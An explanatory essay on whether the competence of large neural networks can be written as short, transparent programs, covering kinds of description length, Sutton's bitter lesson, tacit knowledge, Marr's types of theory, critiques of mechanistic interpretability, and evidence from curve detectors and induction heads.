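# Whether the competence of large neural networks can be compressed into short, transparent programs

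## What the question asks: weights, programs and three kinds of length

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, and an automatic procedure called training sets them. Neural networks classify images, play board games and write software. The largest have trillions of weights, and no one can tell how such a network works just by reading them.

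Researchers disagree about what the unreadability of a network's weights means. The weights may be a clumsy way of storing something much shorter, which someone could in principle write as an ordinary program and check line by line. Or the skill itself may involve so many particulars that any faithful description would be comparable in size to the weights. The dispute is about how short a program could be while matching the network's competence, meaning its measured performance on a stated task at a stated level of accuracy. "Short" has at least three meanings here, and a program can be short in one sense but impractically long in another.

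### From training code to weights

Training starts with random weights. To train an image classifier, a program runs a labelled photograph through the network, compares the output with the correct label and computes an error. It then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, explains that this calculation reaches back from the output to weights many layers away. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with more photographs until the error stops falling. AlexNet, the eight-layer network whose 2012 results brought the method to wide attention, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. Language models are trained the same way on text. The output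 is a guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the correct answer is the token that came next.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write that fewer than 100 lines of code are enough for a network that can learn to recognise objects, though the trained network has millions of weights. Students learn this code in a university course. Lillicrap and Kording can inspect every weight, but they write that neither they nor anyone they know can say how such a network labels a picture as a cat or a dog, or why it prefers one move to another in the board game Go.

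A complete record of a network's weights can leave its workings obscure, because the effect of each weight depends on what reaches it from earlier layers and on what later layers do with the result. A person could work through AlexNet's arithmetic for one photograph by hand in a few decades. She would then have the network's answer but no reason for it, and she would have to start again to learn what the network does with a slightly different photograph.

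One response is to explain the recipe for producing a network instead of its weights. Lindsay describes researchers who treat the network's layout, training objective and learning rule as the compact description, and Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists study the brain in the same way. The recipe is short, but it cannot label a photograph until someone adds the data, and Lillicrap and Kording hold that most of the information in a working model comes from the data. Lindsay asks whether a description of vision must include all of ImageNet. For Lillicrap and Kording, a fuller understanding would be an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a strong image or Go network directly, without training, but they knew of none in 2019. Researchers have since recovered the procedures inside a few small networks, including one that adds numbers modulo 113, but these are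 far smaller than the models that companies now release.

The size of those models is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, a language model for software work, on 1 December 2026. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.2 terabytes, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists that version of the download at 2.22 terabytes. The default version, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, uses a 4-bit format. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 550 gigabytes, but the file is 626 gigabytes. Part of the difference is a scale factor that the format adds for every 32 weights, and Amazon presumably keeps some parts of the network at higher precision. Reading the weights at one per second would take about 35,000 years. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has an even larger open model, with 2.8 trillion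 parameters according to the model card *Kimi K3*.

### Three lengths

A description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a given language. Ergo's 626-gigabyte file, plus the small program that runs it, is one description of Ergo's competence, so the shortest description cannot be longer than that. How much shorter it could be depends on the conditions the description has to meet.

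The most permissive measure is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who first published on it in 1963. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, with no limit on running time. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator from one language to the other. For a skill rather than a particular file, the equivalent is the length of the shortest program that performs the task to the required standard. Nobody has a general method for computing it.

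Go shows how permissive Kolmogorov's measure is. A program that plays perfect Go fits on about a page, so Go is simple by that measure. The program lists every legal move and every reply, to the end of every possible game, then picks the move that guarantees the best result. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of possible games at more than 10 to the power 10^48, so no computer will ever finish choosing the opening move. They treat Go as a game that needs more rules than anyone can count. This is compatible with Go having a short program, because their claim is that the *instantaneous* valuation of a position has no known compact form.

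The measure that fits their claim is time-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest program that performs the task within a fixed limit on computation. With only a few seconds per move, the exhaustive search is useless. The limit makes little difference in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), because an ordinary laptop can search all 255,168 possible games. Lillicrap and Kording also give three rules that are enough to avoid ever losing.

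Most people who ask whether a network has a short form have a stricter kind of length in mind, that of the shortest *transparent* program. A program is transparent if a competent reader can explain why it gives each output and predict what a change to it would do. The page of Go code above meets this standard but is too slow to be useful. A Go network's weights, packaged with the code that runs them, make a useful program, but an opaque one. It is not known whether any program is both transparent and fast enough to play Go, or how long such a program would have to be.

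Each added condition can only remove candidate programs, so the shortest program with no time limit is never longer than the shortest one that meets a time limit, which is never longer than the shortest transparent program that meets the same limit. A proof that a skill has no short program would therefore also rule out a short transparent one, but a proof that a short program exists would leave open whether it runs in a reasonable time and whether anyone could understand it.

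### A table of sums, clean and corrupted

Addition modulo 113 adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A table of every such sum has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 values and takes about 6.8 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 113), so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits, or roughly 11 kilobytes. The rule is one line, (a + b) mod 113. A Python program of fewer than 60 characters can print the table, which is nearly two hundred times longer than the program. The program is also fast, and a schoolchild can check it, so all three lengths are small.

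Now corrupt the table. Choose a tenth of the entries at random, 1,277 of them, and replace each with a wrong value, also chosen at random. The one-line rule still gets 90% of the table right. A program that gets all of it right has to carry a list of exceptions. Recording which 1,277 of the 12,769 positions changed takes about 6,000 bits if one codes the list efficiently, and recording the new values takes another 8,700, so the exceptions cost about 14,700 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. The cost climbs as the corruption spreads:

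| Entries changed at random | Share of the table the one-line rule gets right | Bytes needed to list the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 128 | 99% | about 240 |
| 1,277 | 90% | about 1,800 |
| 2,554 | 80% | about 3,300 |
| 6,385 | 50% | about 7,000 |

A cleverer programmer could hardly do better, because there are far fewer short programs than corrupted tables. There are about 2^14,675 ways to corrupt exactly 1,277 entries, but fewer than 2^14,655 programs shorter than 14,655 bits, and each program prints at most one table. So fewer than one corrupted table in a million has a description even 20 bits shorter than the full list of exceptions.

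This argument holds only if the changes are truly random. Suppose instead that they came from a pseudo-random generator, a small program that turns a starting number, or seed, into a long stream of digits with no visible pattern. Then the rule, the generator and the seed together would make a very short exact program. But someone with only the table would see noise and have almost no chance of finding the seed. Nobody knows in advance which case applies to a real network, so years of failing to find a short program are only fairly weak evidence that none exists.

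There is also an old argument that short programs deserve more trust. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for them into a theory of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It averages the predictions of every program whose output agrees with the observations so far, with each program counting half as much for every extra bit of length. If an observer has seen only half of the clean table, the one-line rule fits, but so does a program that follows the rule everywhere except at one hidden entry. The second program has to specify which entry and which wrong value, which takes about 20 more bits, so it counts roughly a millionth as much. No computer can carry out the full calculation, since it ranges over all possible programs, including those that never stop. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, is a related prior that is computable and penalises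 running time as well as length.

### What a compression claim has to name

A claim that some network has been, or cannot be, compressed means little unless it includes the task, the accuracy kept and the computing budget. For example, a one-line program can reproduce the corrupted table at 90% accuracy but not at 100%, and a page of code can play perfect Go only if it has no time limit.

Everyday engineering bears this out. The most common way to shrink a network is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a version of a trillion-parameter Moonshot model, uses 4 bits per weight instead of 16 and takes up about 75% less disk space. NVIDIA reports that a 4-bit version of its Nemotron 3 Ultra matches the 16-bit original on nearly every benchmark, though it is describing its own product. The results are more mixed for a 4-bit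 version of another model, Inkling-Small, according to a model card hosted by FriendliAI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score fell from 89.19% to 87.98%. On BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, the share of exactly right calls rose by 0.22 points, a difference of three calls in 1,351. But the average across BFCL's categories fell by 5.55 points. That average counts small and large categories equally, so a few changed answers in a small category can change it substantially. How much performance the compression appears to lose therefore depends on which score is used.

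For language models, the loss is a measure closer to description length. It reflects how much probability a model gives to text it has not seen. Mint cites Amazon's own measurement for Ergo's base model (the network before its final rounds of training), which is 0.1559 nats per byte on unseen code. That is about 0.22 bits per character, compared with 8 bits uncompressed. To match Ergo at predicting code, a readable program would have to reach the same figure on the same files, at a speed someone would pay for.

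Engineers can also shrink networks by deleting weights or by training a small network to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Lindsay cites work in which researchers could predict up to 95% of a network's weights from the remaining 5%, and takes it as a sign that more condensed descriptions are possible. For networks that classify ImageNet photographs, Lillicrap and Kording estimated in 2019 that the practical minimum was about 100,000 parameters, or 400 kilobytes at 32 bits each. They add that nobody can read these small networks either, or even networks that only recognise handwritten digits.

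Shrinking a network and translating it into code are different achievements. Shrinking shows that the original file was longer than it needed to be, and it lowers the upper bound on time-bounded complexity. The result is still a grid of numbers, and a reader who couldn't explain why the large network called a picture a cat can't explain it for the small one either. A translation replaces the numbers with named quantities and explicit steps that a person can follow and deliberately change. It might be longer than the shrunken weights, because explanation takes up room, and still be more useful to anyone who has to check the system.

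The same limits would apply to an advanced AI used to rebuild neural systems in transparent form. Greater programming skill would help it find a short, readable program if one exists, but it could not write one if the task, required accuracy and budget made that impossible. It would then have to deliver a program that was longer, slower or less competent than people had hoped.

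## The case that learned skill cannot be shortened

Some researchers expect the search for a short program to fail. They think a trained network is large because the world it learned from is full of details, and that any program matching its performance would have to contain about as many of them. The best-known statement of this position comes from Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning.

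### Knowledge that people built in

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over seventy years of AI research, methods built on human knowledge repeatedly lost to general methods that used more computation, and it gives examples from four fields. Most chess researchers tried to build in an understanding of the game's special structure, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Go researchers spent another twenty years using human knowledge to avoid search, until programs that combined search with learning from self-play overtook them. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Early vision methods looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but deep networks now do much better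 with little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, and a few invariances.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who writes knowledge into a program gets an early improvement and then stalls, while search and learning keep improving as computers do. He therefore advises researchers to work on search and learning. He also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He writes that space, objects, other agents and symmetries are part of an endlessly complex outside world, and that people should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

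The history supports Sutton's advice better than it supports his claim about minds. In each field, what a machine could find with enough computation beat what people already knew. That leaves open how long the machine's knowledge would be if written down. The right program may be too long for anyone to write, or it may be fairly short and nobody guessed it. Chess is an awkward example for a claim about length, since Sutton calls the winning approach the simpler one. The code for looking ahead through moves and replies fits in a few pages. The 1997 program also contained a good deal of hand-written chess knowledge, but it stood out for the number of positions it could examine.

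Failure to find a short program is stronger evidence that none exists when the search was more likely to find one. Suppose someone thinks a short program for some skill is as likely to exist as not. If researchers had a 90% chance of finding any such program that existed, their failure should lower her estimate from 50% to about 9%. If they had a 10% chance, her estimate should fall only to about 47%. People writing rules by hand could try only programs small enough for a team to write, so their failure is good evidence against a program of a few pages but very weak evidence against one of several million lines.

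### Skill that nobody can put into words

Hand-written rules are also limited to what experts can put into words. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a 1970s expert system for diagnosing bacterial infections. Its programmers asked doctors how they recognised an infection and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had already named this gap in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students have to learn at the bedside how to apply these lists. The British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was only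 one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

Tacit knowledge of this kind, skill that people can use but cannot state as rules, explains why interviewing experts produces weak programs. Whether the rules exist is a separate question. Polanyi grants that someone might find out how cyclists balance; his point is that people could ride before anyone had. In one experiment he cites, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables these were, they picked the wrong ones. Their knowledge was tacit, yet all of it could be written as a list of syllables, which the experimenters already had.

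Polanyi's objection to writing skills down is that studies of their parts are always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every part still has to discover the knack of coordinating them. A computer can follow instructions without this knack, but someone has to write the coordination into the instructions, and a list of the muscle movements used in riding a bicycle would not include it.

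### Problems without a clean theory

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT, distinguished two types of theory in *Artificial Intelligence* (Marr 1977), and the distinction helps explain what it would mean for a skill to have no short form. A problem has a Type 1 theory if someone can state what is being computed, and why, separately from any procedure for computing it. His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Its mathematics is settled, and engineers choose among several algorithms for computing it. A problem has only a Type 2 theory when many processes solve it by acting together and their interaction is "its own simplest description".

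Marr's example of a Type 2 problem was protein folding, in which a long chain of amino acids folds into a stable shape. Only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and they change over time. A simplified theory has to ignore some of them, so it goes wrong. Marr thought there was a spectrum between the two types, and suspected that English grammar might lie towards the Type 2 end, as a bundle of useful conventions for turning thoughts into a string of words.

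Marr also discussed Béla Julesz's proposal that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics, such as how often each pair of brightnesses occurs at a given spacing. Julesz then found textures that differed in their pair statistics but still looked the same. Marr replaced the rule with a collection of grouping processes that were messy in their details and had seemingly arbitrary preferences for vertical or horizontal arrangements. If most of vision and language is like this, a large network may be close to the shortest description of what it does.

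But Marr's main warning was that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that there isn't one. A big, clumsy program that works may hide the decisions that would have revealed the theory. By his standard, a trained network is a Type 2 solution with excellent performance, and anyone who says that no clean theory exists needs some evidence beyond that performance.

Researchers are also poor judges of which problems are clean. Marr listed generalized cylinders, a scheme for describing solid shapes, as a Type 1 success, but Sutton lists them among the ideas that vision researchers have discarded. Protein folding has gone as Marr expected, since AlphaFold, a trained neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts structures well without anyone having first written down a theory of folding. The network's weights may still contain something like one.

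### Where the information comes from

Lillicrap and Kording make an argument that depends less on failed attempts. They start with lists of rules for playing a game well, such as the three for noughts and crosses, which can be ranked by importance. They think the rules for Go are heavy-tailed, meaning that the rules left off any short list of the best ones still carry a great deal of information about how to play better.

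Suppose a game has a million rules, and the second-best rule is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on. The top 100 rules supply 36% of the total value, and the top 10,000 supply 68%. If each rule were instead worth half as much as the one before it, the top ten would supply 99.9%. A short book could teach the second game but not the first.

People have written Go books for a very long time without managing to distil the game, which is part of the evidence that it has a long tail. Lillicrap and Kording also calculate that there are 10^1600 plausible games, assuming about 800 moves with 100 options at each. Knowledge that rules out half of those games leaves about 10^1599.7, so they call it essentially useless. But a game can have an enormous number of possible plays and a tiny set of rules for winning. In Nim, players take turns removing stones from one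 of several heaps, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Adding heaps makes the number of possible games as large as one likes, yet a player can win from any winnable position by writing the heap sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of ones in each column. Nobody knows of a rule like that for Go, but the number of possible games doesn't rule one out.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument about facts is much stronger. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No theory predicts these things, so a system that knows them has to store them. They cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and suggest that we know more than a few bytes about each, possibly megabytes. At one kilobyte per category this comes to 30 megabytes, or around 10,000 pages of text, and at one megabyte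 it comes to 30 gigabytes.

They conclude that what a model learns from the world probably can't be compressed, even if its training code is short, and they expect the same is true of brains. Human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, much of it redundant. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so recording even one bit for each would take more than 16,000 times the capacity of the DNA. Unless the wiring follows a very regular pattern, most of its detail has to come from somewhere other than DNA.

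How widely this argument applies depends on the source of the training data, and it doesn't cover every Go program. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that it improved on its predecessor by using no human knowledge and learning only from experience. Its training data came from the rules of the game, the learning code and random numbers, so with a fixed random seed and exactly repeatable arithmetic, the code and the seed are a complete and very short description of its final weights. This gives the weights low Kolmogorov complexity, although using the description would mean repeating the whole of the training before the first move. So for Go, the claim that skill can't be shortened has to include a limit on how long the short program may run. An image classifier or a language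 model learns from photographs or text that no short program could generate, and there Lillicrap and Kording's conclusion is much harder to avoid.

Sutton now makes a similar argument about the size of the world. He told Patel that new employees become useful by learning about their particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have taught them in advance. He calls the general idea the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* defines it as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

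This is also why Sutton doesn't champion large language models, though many people cite his essay to justify building bigger ones. He told Patel that they partly fit the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation, but that they also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that ordinary generative AI has no way to identify which of its novel outputs are good. He makes an exception for systems with some check on their results, such as AlphaGo, AlphaFold and Claude Code.

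These arguments are not objections to the size of the models. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, that aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital. If the company succeeds, a faithful translation of that mind into readable code would start to go out of date as soon as it was finished.

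Sutton makes one exception, for mathematics. He told Patel that the empirical world has to be learned, whereas mathematics is more computational, "more like standard planning". He also suggested that language models may solve whole classes of problems because the only way to get some of the answers right is to form something that gets all of them right. If so, even a network trained on a vast amount of text may contain some compact procedures.

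### A terabyte against a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott use the size of neural networks to argue against mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for each task. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that a person can grasp, ideally in short-term memory. They think it unlikely that anyone could distil the model's behaviour into less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If someone could, they add, engineers could presumably make the model orders of magnitude more efficient, and would not have needed such a complex system in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting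 a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

Hinton's remark also relies on nobody having found a short program, which doesn't show that none exists. The comparison of sizes is less decisive than it looks, because a terabyte is a billion times as large as a kilobyte. A program could be a thousand times smaller than a one-terabyte network and still be a gigabyte, far longer than a paragraph. A large network may also have learned a skill that a short program could express. The network that learned to add modulo 113 has far more weights than anyone needs to write down the one-line rule, since training may need more weights than the finished procedure does. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep the same overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a reason to study the whole instead of the parts, but it also suggests that the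 networks are larger than they have to be.

Their point about edge cases is harder to rebut. They argue that much of a model's complexity deals with situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. A summary drops these situations first, and they are often the dangerous ones. The exceptions in the corrupted addition table also took a lot of space to list, but they were random by construction. Real exceptions may have causes in common and so share rules, and researchers have to measure how many do.

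Sutton's history covers attempts to put knowledge into networks, but Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to attempts to extract it from trained ones. One early method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the highlighted regions barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded to other kinds. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed a single task. The team found a group of components that seemed responsible, but the components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

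This record is decent evidence that existing methods find partial explanations that researchers mistake for complete ones. It is weaker evidence about what the networks contain, since it covers about a decade of work with fairly crude tools. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from it that researchers should study patterns of activity across many neurons, which they can detect and adjust without decoding the network into steps.

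### Systems that have to be run

Another argument, from *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from ecology. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without working through every moment in between. An irreducible system has no such shortcut, and any simplified model of it gets the details wrong. The paper argues that advanced AI systems will probably be irreducible, as ecosystems often are, so the most efficient way to find out what one will do is to run it.

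An irreducible system could have a one-line program, because irreducibility limits only how quickly anyone can predict a system, whatever the length of its description. The ecologists the essay quotes say that even simple deterministic processes can produce states that nobody can foresee without letting the process run. The argument does count against transparency, which depends on prediction, but some predictions may remain easy. One commenter on the essay observed that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, though anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The author agreed about the moves and said that he was not completely pessimistic about coarse predictions like this.

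Most people who argue that learned skill can't be shortened don't claim to have proved it, although theorists have proved that sufficiently powerful general predictors must themselves be complex. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet. They also consider that this may be impossible, in which case they think researchers should look for a way to prove it. A third possibility they consider is that future AI systems may understand what people can't.

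Patel put a version of this last possibility to Sutton. He said human researchers never had time to hand-build a solution for every task, but after human-level AI there might be millions of artificial researchers, their number growing with computing power. Sutton was sceptical. He said AlphaZero got better by dropping human expertise, and asked why an agent should take instruction from other agents when learning from experience has worked so well. When pressed, he called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history, and said it doesn't necessarily apply to the next seventy.

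## The case that trained networks contain compact algorithms

Other researchers think that training already finds the compact programs that people failed to write. In a discussion at the launch of GPT-4.5, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked his colleague Dan Selsam why unsupervised learning works, meaning why a model becomes so capable just by predicting unlabelled text. Selsam answered "Compression" and went on to discuss Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that favours short programs. Many people at the large AI companies, and many who study the insides of networks, hold some version of the view that deep learning succeeds because it is a practical way of searching for simple programs that explain the data. The idea is not widely accepted in machine learning, and its defenders present it as a hypothesis.

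If trained networks contain compact algorithms, their weights encode those algorithms in a roundabout way, and someone may be able to write them out in a more orderly form. How long the result would be depends partly on what counts as a program.

### Programs made of small pieces

Every network is trivially a program, because a computer runs it. Defenders of the hypothesis make the stronger claim that training configures a network into a meaningful circuit. They compare the network to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The network's layout is the grid and its weights are the configuration.

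A program here is a set of simple pieces, each acting on only a few inputs, with the output of one piece feeding into others. The standard models of computation all fit this description. A Turing machine reads one cell of its tape at a time, and a gate in a Boolean circuit takes two or three bits. The limit on inputs is needed because a single piece that took the whole input would just be a lookup table.

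Suppose we want to know whether a string of 20 bits contains an odd number of ones. A table listing the answer for every possible string has 1,048,576 rows. A program can instead compare the first two bits, compare the result with the third bit, and so on. This takes 19 steps, each of which needs a table of only four rows. For 1,000 bits the program takes 999 steps, while the full table would have far more rows than there are atoms in the universe.

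But the definition is very broad. Two-input gates can reproduce any table of ones and zeros, even one filled in by coin tosses. For almost every such table with 20 input bits, the smallest circuit has tens of thousands of gates, and only the coin tosses explain them. So the hypothesis implies little about length unless it also specifies how many pieces there are and how often the network reuses them.

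### Arguments from what networks manage to do

One argument for the hypothesis starts from the fact that networks can handle photographs at all. The universal approximation theorem says that a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, given enough neurons. For arbitrary functions, the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because the construction is in effect a smooth lookup table. In 1989 the mathematicians Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved that other methods do no better if their parameters vary continuously with the function they approximate. Such a method needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters to approximate every function with d inputs and smoothness r within an error ε. With an error of 0.1 and a smoothness of 2, that is about 100,000 parameters for ten inputs and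 10^50 for a hundred.

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, takes in about 150,000 numbers per photograph. The formula gives roughly 10^75,000 parameters for arbitrary functions of that many inputs, but InceptionV1 has fewer than ten million. So the function that distinguishes a dog from a coffee mug must be very unusual, with structure that the network uses.

Defenders of the hypothesis think the structure is composition. A network of reasonable size can perform any task that has a Boolean circuit of reasonable size. Results about depth also support their view. One example uses a function that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the result is over 1, subtracts it from 2. Applying this function 20 times produces a sawtooth with 1,048,576 straight segments. A 20-layer network can compute the sawtooth with 40 neurons, two per layer. A single-layer network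 of the same kind needs over a million, because each neuron can add only one bend. Functions that benefit this much from depth tend to be ones that somebody can build step by step.

No one has proved that composition is what makes real tasks learnable, and some other kind of structure might be responsible. Even if it is composition, the argument only rules out something the size of a full lookup table. Ten million parameters is tiny next to 10^75,000, but so is ten trillion. The argument therefore doesn't show whether the program would take one page or a million.

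A second argument is that training favours simple programs over memorisation. According to classical statistics, a model with far more parameters than it needs should memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and it classified new photographs well. They then gave the photographs random labels and trained the same network again. It learned almost all of the random labels but did no better than chance on new photographs. The network could therefore have memorised the true labels, yet training on them produced a model that generalised. Defenders of the hypothesis say this is because a fairly simple program can produce the true labels, while only a lookup table can reproduce the random ones.

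Theorists haven't agreed on why this happens. One proposal is that training tends to settle where small changes to the weights barely alter the error. Even if training prefers simple programs, the learned program may not be short, because how much complexity is worthwhile depends on how much data there is. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so a list of their labels takes about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. A program that predicts the labels is simpler than the list only if it is shorter than that. The limit is much looser for a language model. In Solomonoff's scheme, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down is worth having once it has improved predictions by more than 1,000 bits in total. If it saves a tenth of a bit each time it applies, it has to apply more than 10,000 times, or about once per billion tokens in a training set of ten trillion. So even a learner with a perfect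 preference for short programs would pick up an enormous number of rare rules from that much text, which is the long tail that Lillicrap and Kording expect.

The third argument is that separately trained networks end up alike. Networks develop similar patterns of internal activity even when they have different starting weights or different architectures. Researchers can often convert the activity of a convolutional network into that of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a single linear map, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, represents a photograph of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" in similar ways. The filters in the first layers of vision networks also resemble cells in the visual cortex of primates. On the hypothesis, these similarities arise because these separate processes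 all find the same few good programs.

Its defenders accept that the similarity may partly come from the training method, which nearly all these networks share. Similarity also isn't evidence that what the networks learned can be described briefly. Two accurate street maps of Paris both contain a lot of detail, and they agree almost everywhere because they describe the same city.

### Detectors built from detectors

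The most direct evidence comes from researchers who looked inside a real network and found steps they could follow. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and passes on the total if it is positive. Some neurons in the early layers respond to edges and curves, and some in later layers respond to wheels, windows or dog heads.

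The curve detectors are the best-studied case. Each responds to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle, and together they cover every angle. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one detector, its response faded and the next detector in the family began to respond. The weights between an earlier curve detector and a later one form a five-by-five grid. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along a curve. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later one. Olah and colleagues later set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

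Olah and colleagues found that the weights rotate along with the detector's orientation. Suppose each layer has ten orientations. That makes 100 pairs of detectors, each with a grid of 25 weights, or 2,500 weights in total. If only the angle between the two detectors matters, ten grids (250 numbers) and a one-sentence rule for rotating them can replace all 2,500.

Later layers combine the earlier ones in ways that a programmer might have chosen. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. To detect dog heads, the network has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The network could have used a cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised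 that training had found the more careful one. A follow-up, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah et al., 2020), sorts the neurons of the first five layers into groups that range from simple edge detectors to detectors of complex patterns.

The network is much less tidy elsewhere. The layer after the car detector spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a neuron just for cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two such neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a reader can't consider those connections separately. Even the curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role nobody had worked out. The same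 curve detectors turned up in AlexNet and two other networks, but Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and said they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model.

### A copying rule in language models

Language models provide another example, the induction head. An attention head is a part of a transformer that lets one position in a text draw on information from earlier positions. An induction head uses this information to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. For example, if the text so far is "Nora Blick phoned and Nora", an induction head makes "Blick" more likely as the next word.

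An attention head in an earlier layer copies the identity of each token to the next position, so the position of "Blick" holds a record that "Nora" came just before it. At the final "Nora", the induction head in a later layer attends to the earlier position whose record matches the current token. That is the position of "Blick", so the head raises the probability that "Blick" comes next.

An induction head finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and predicts whatever followed it. A programmer could write this rule in a few lines, and it works for a surname that never occurred in training, since the head looks up the answer in the text itself. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions as a text goes on. The heads form quite suddenly during training,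 just as in-context learning improves sharply. The researchers had strong causal evidence of the connection in small models but only correlations in large ones.

An induction head is close to an ideal example for the hypothesis, because it is general, short and easy to read. But it can only repeat what the text already contains. It doesn't help predict a character's name the first time it appears, or what that character is likely to say on the phone, and a language model's loss depends on those predictions as well.

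### Structure as compressibility

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a philosophical reason why there should be algorithms for a network to find. They define structure as compressibility, so a system has structure if the process that generates it can be described in fewer bits than the observations take up. Their example is an idealised pendulum. Recording its position a hundred times a second for an hour, at two bytes per reading, produces 720 kilobytes, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce every reading. Training data comes from a world with such regularities, and a model generalises to the extent that it captures them. They also borrow an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. They think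 it would likewise be a miracle if networks predicted so well without containing something that corresponds to the world.

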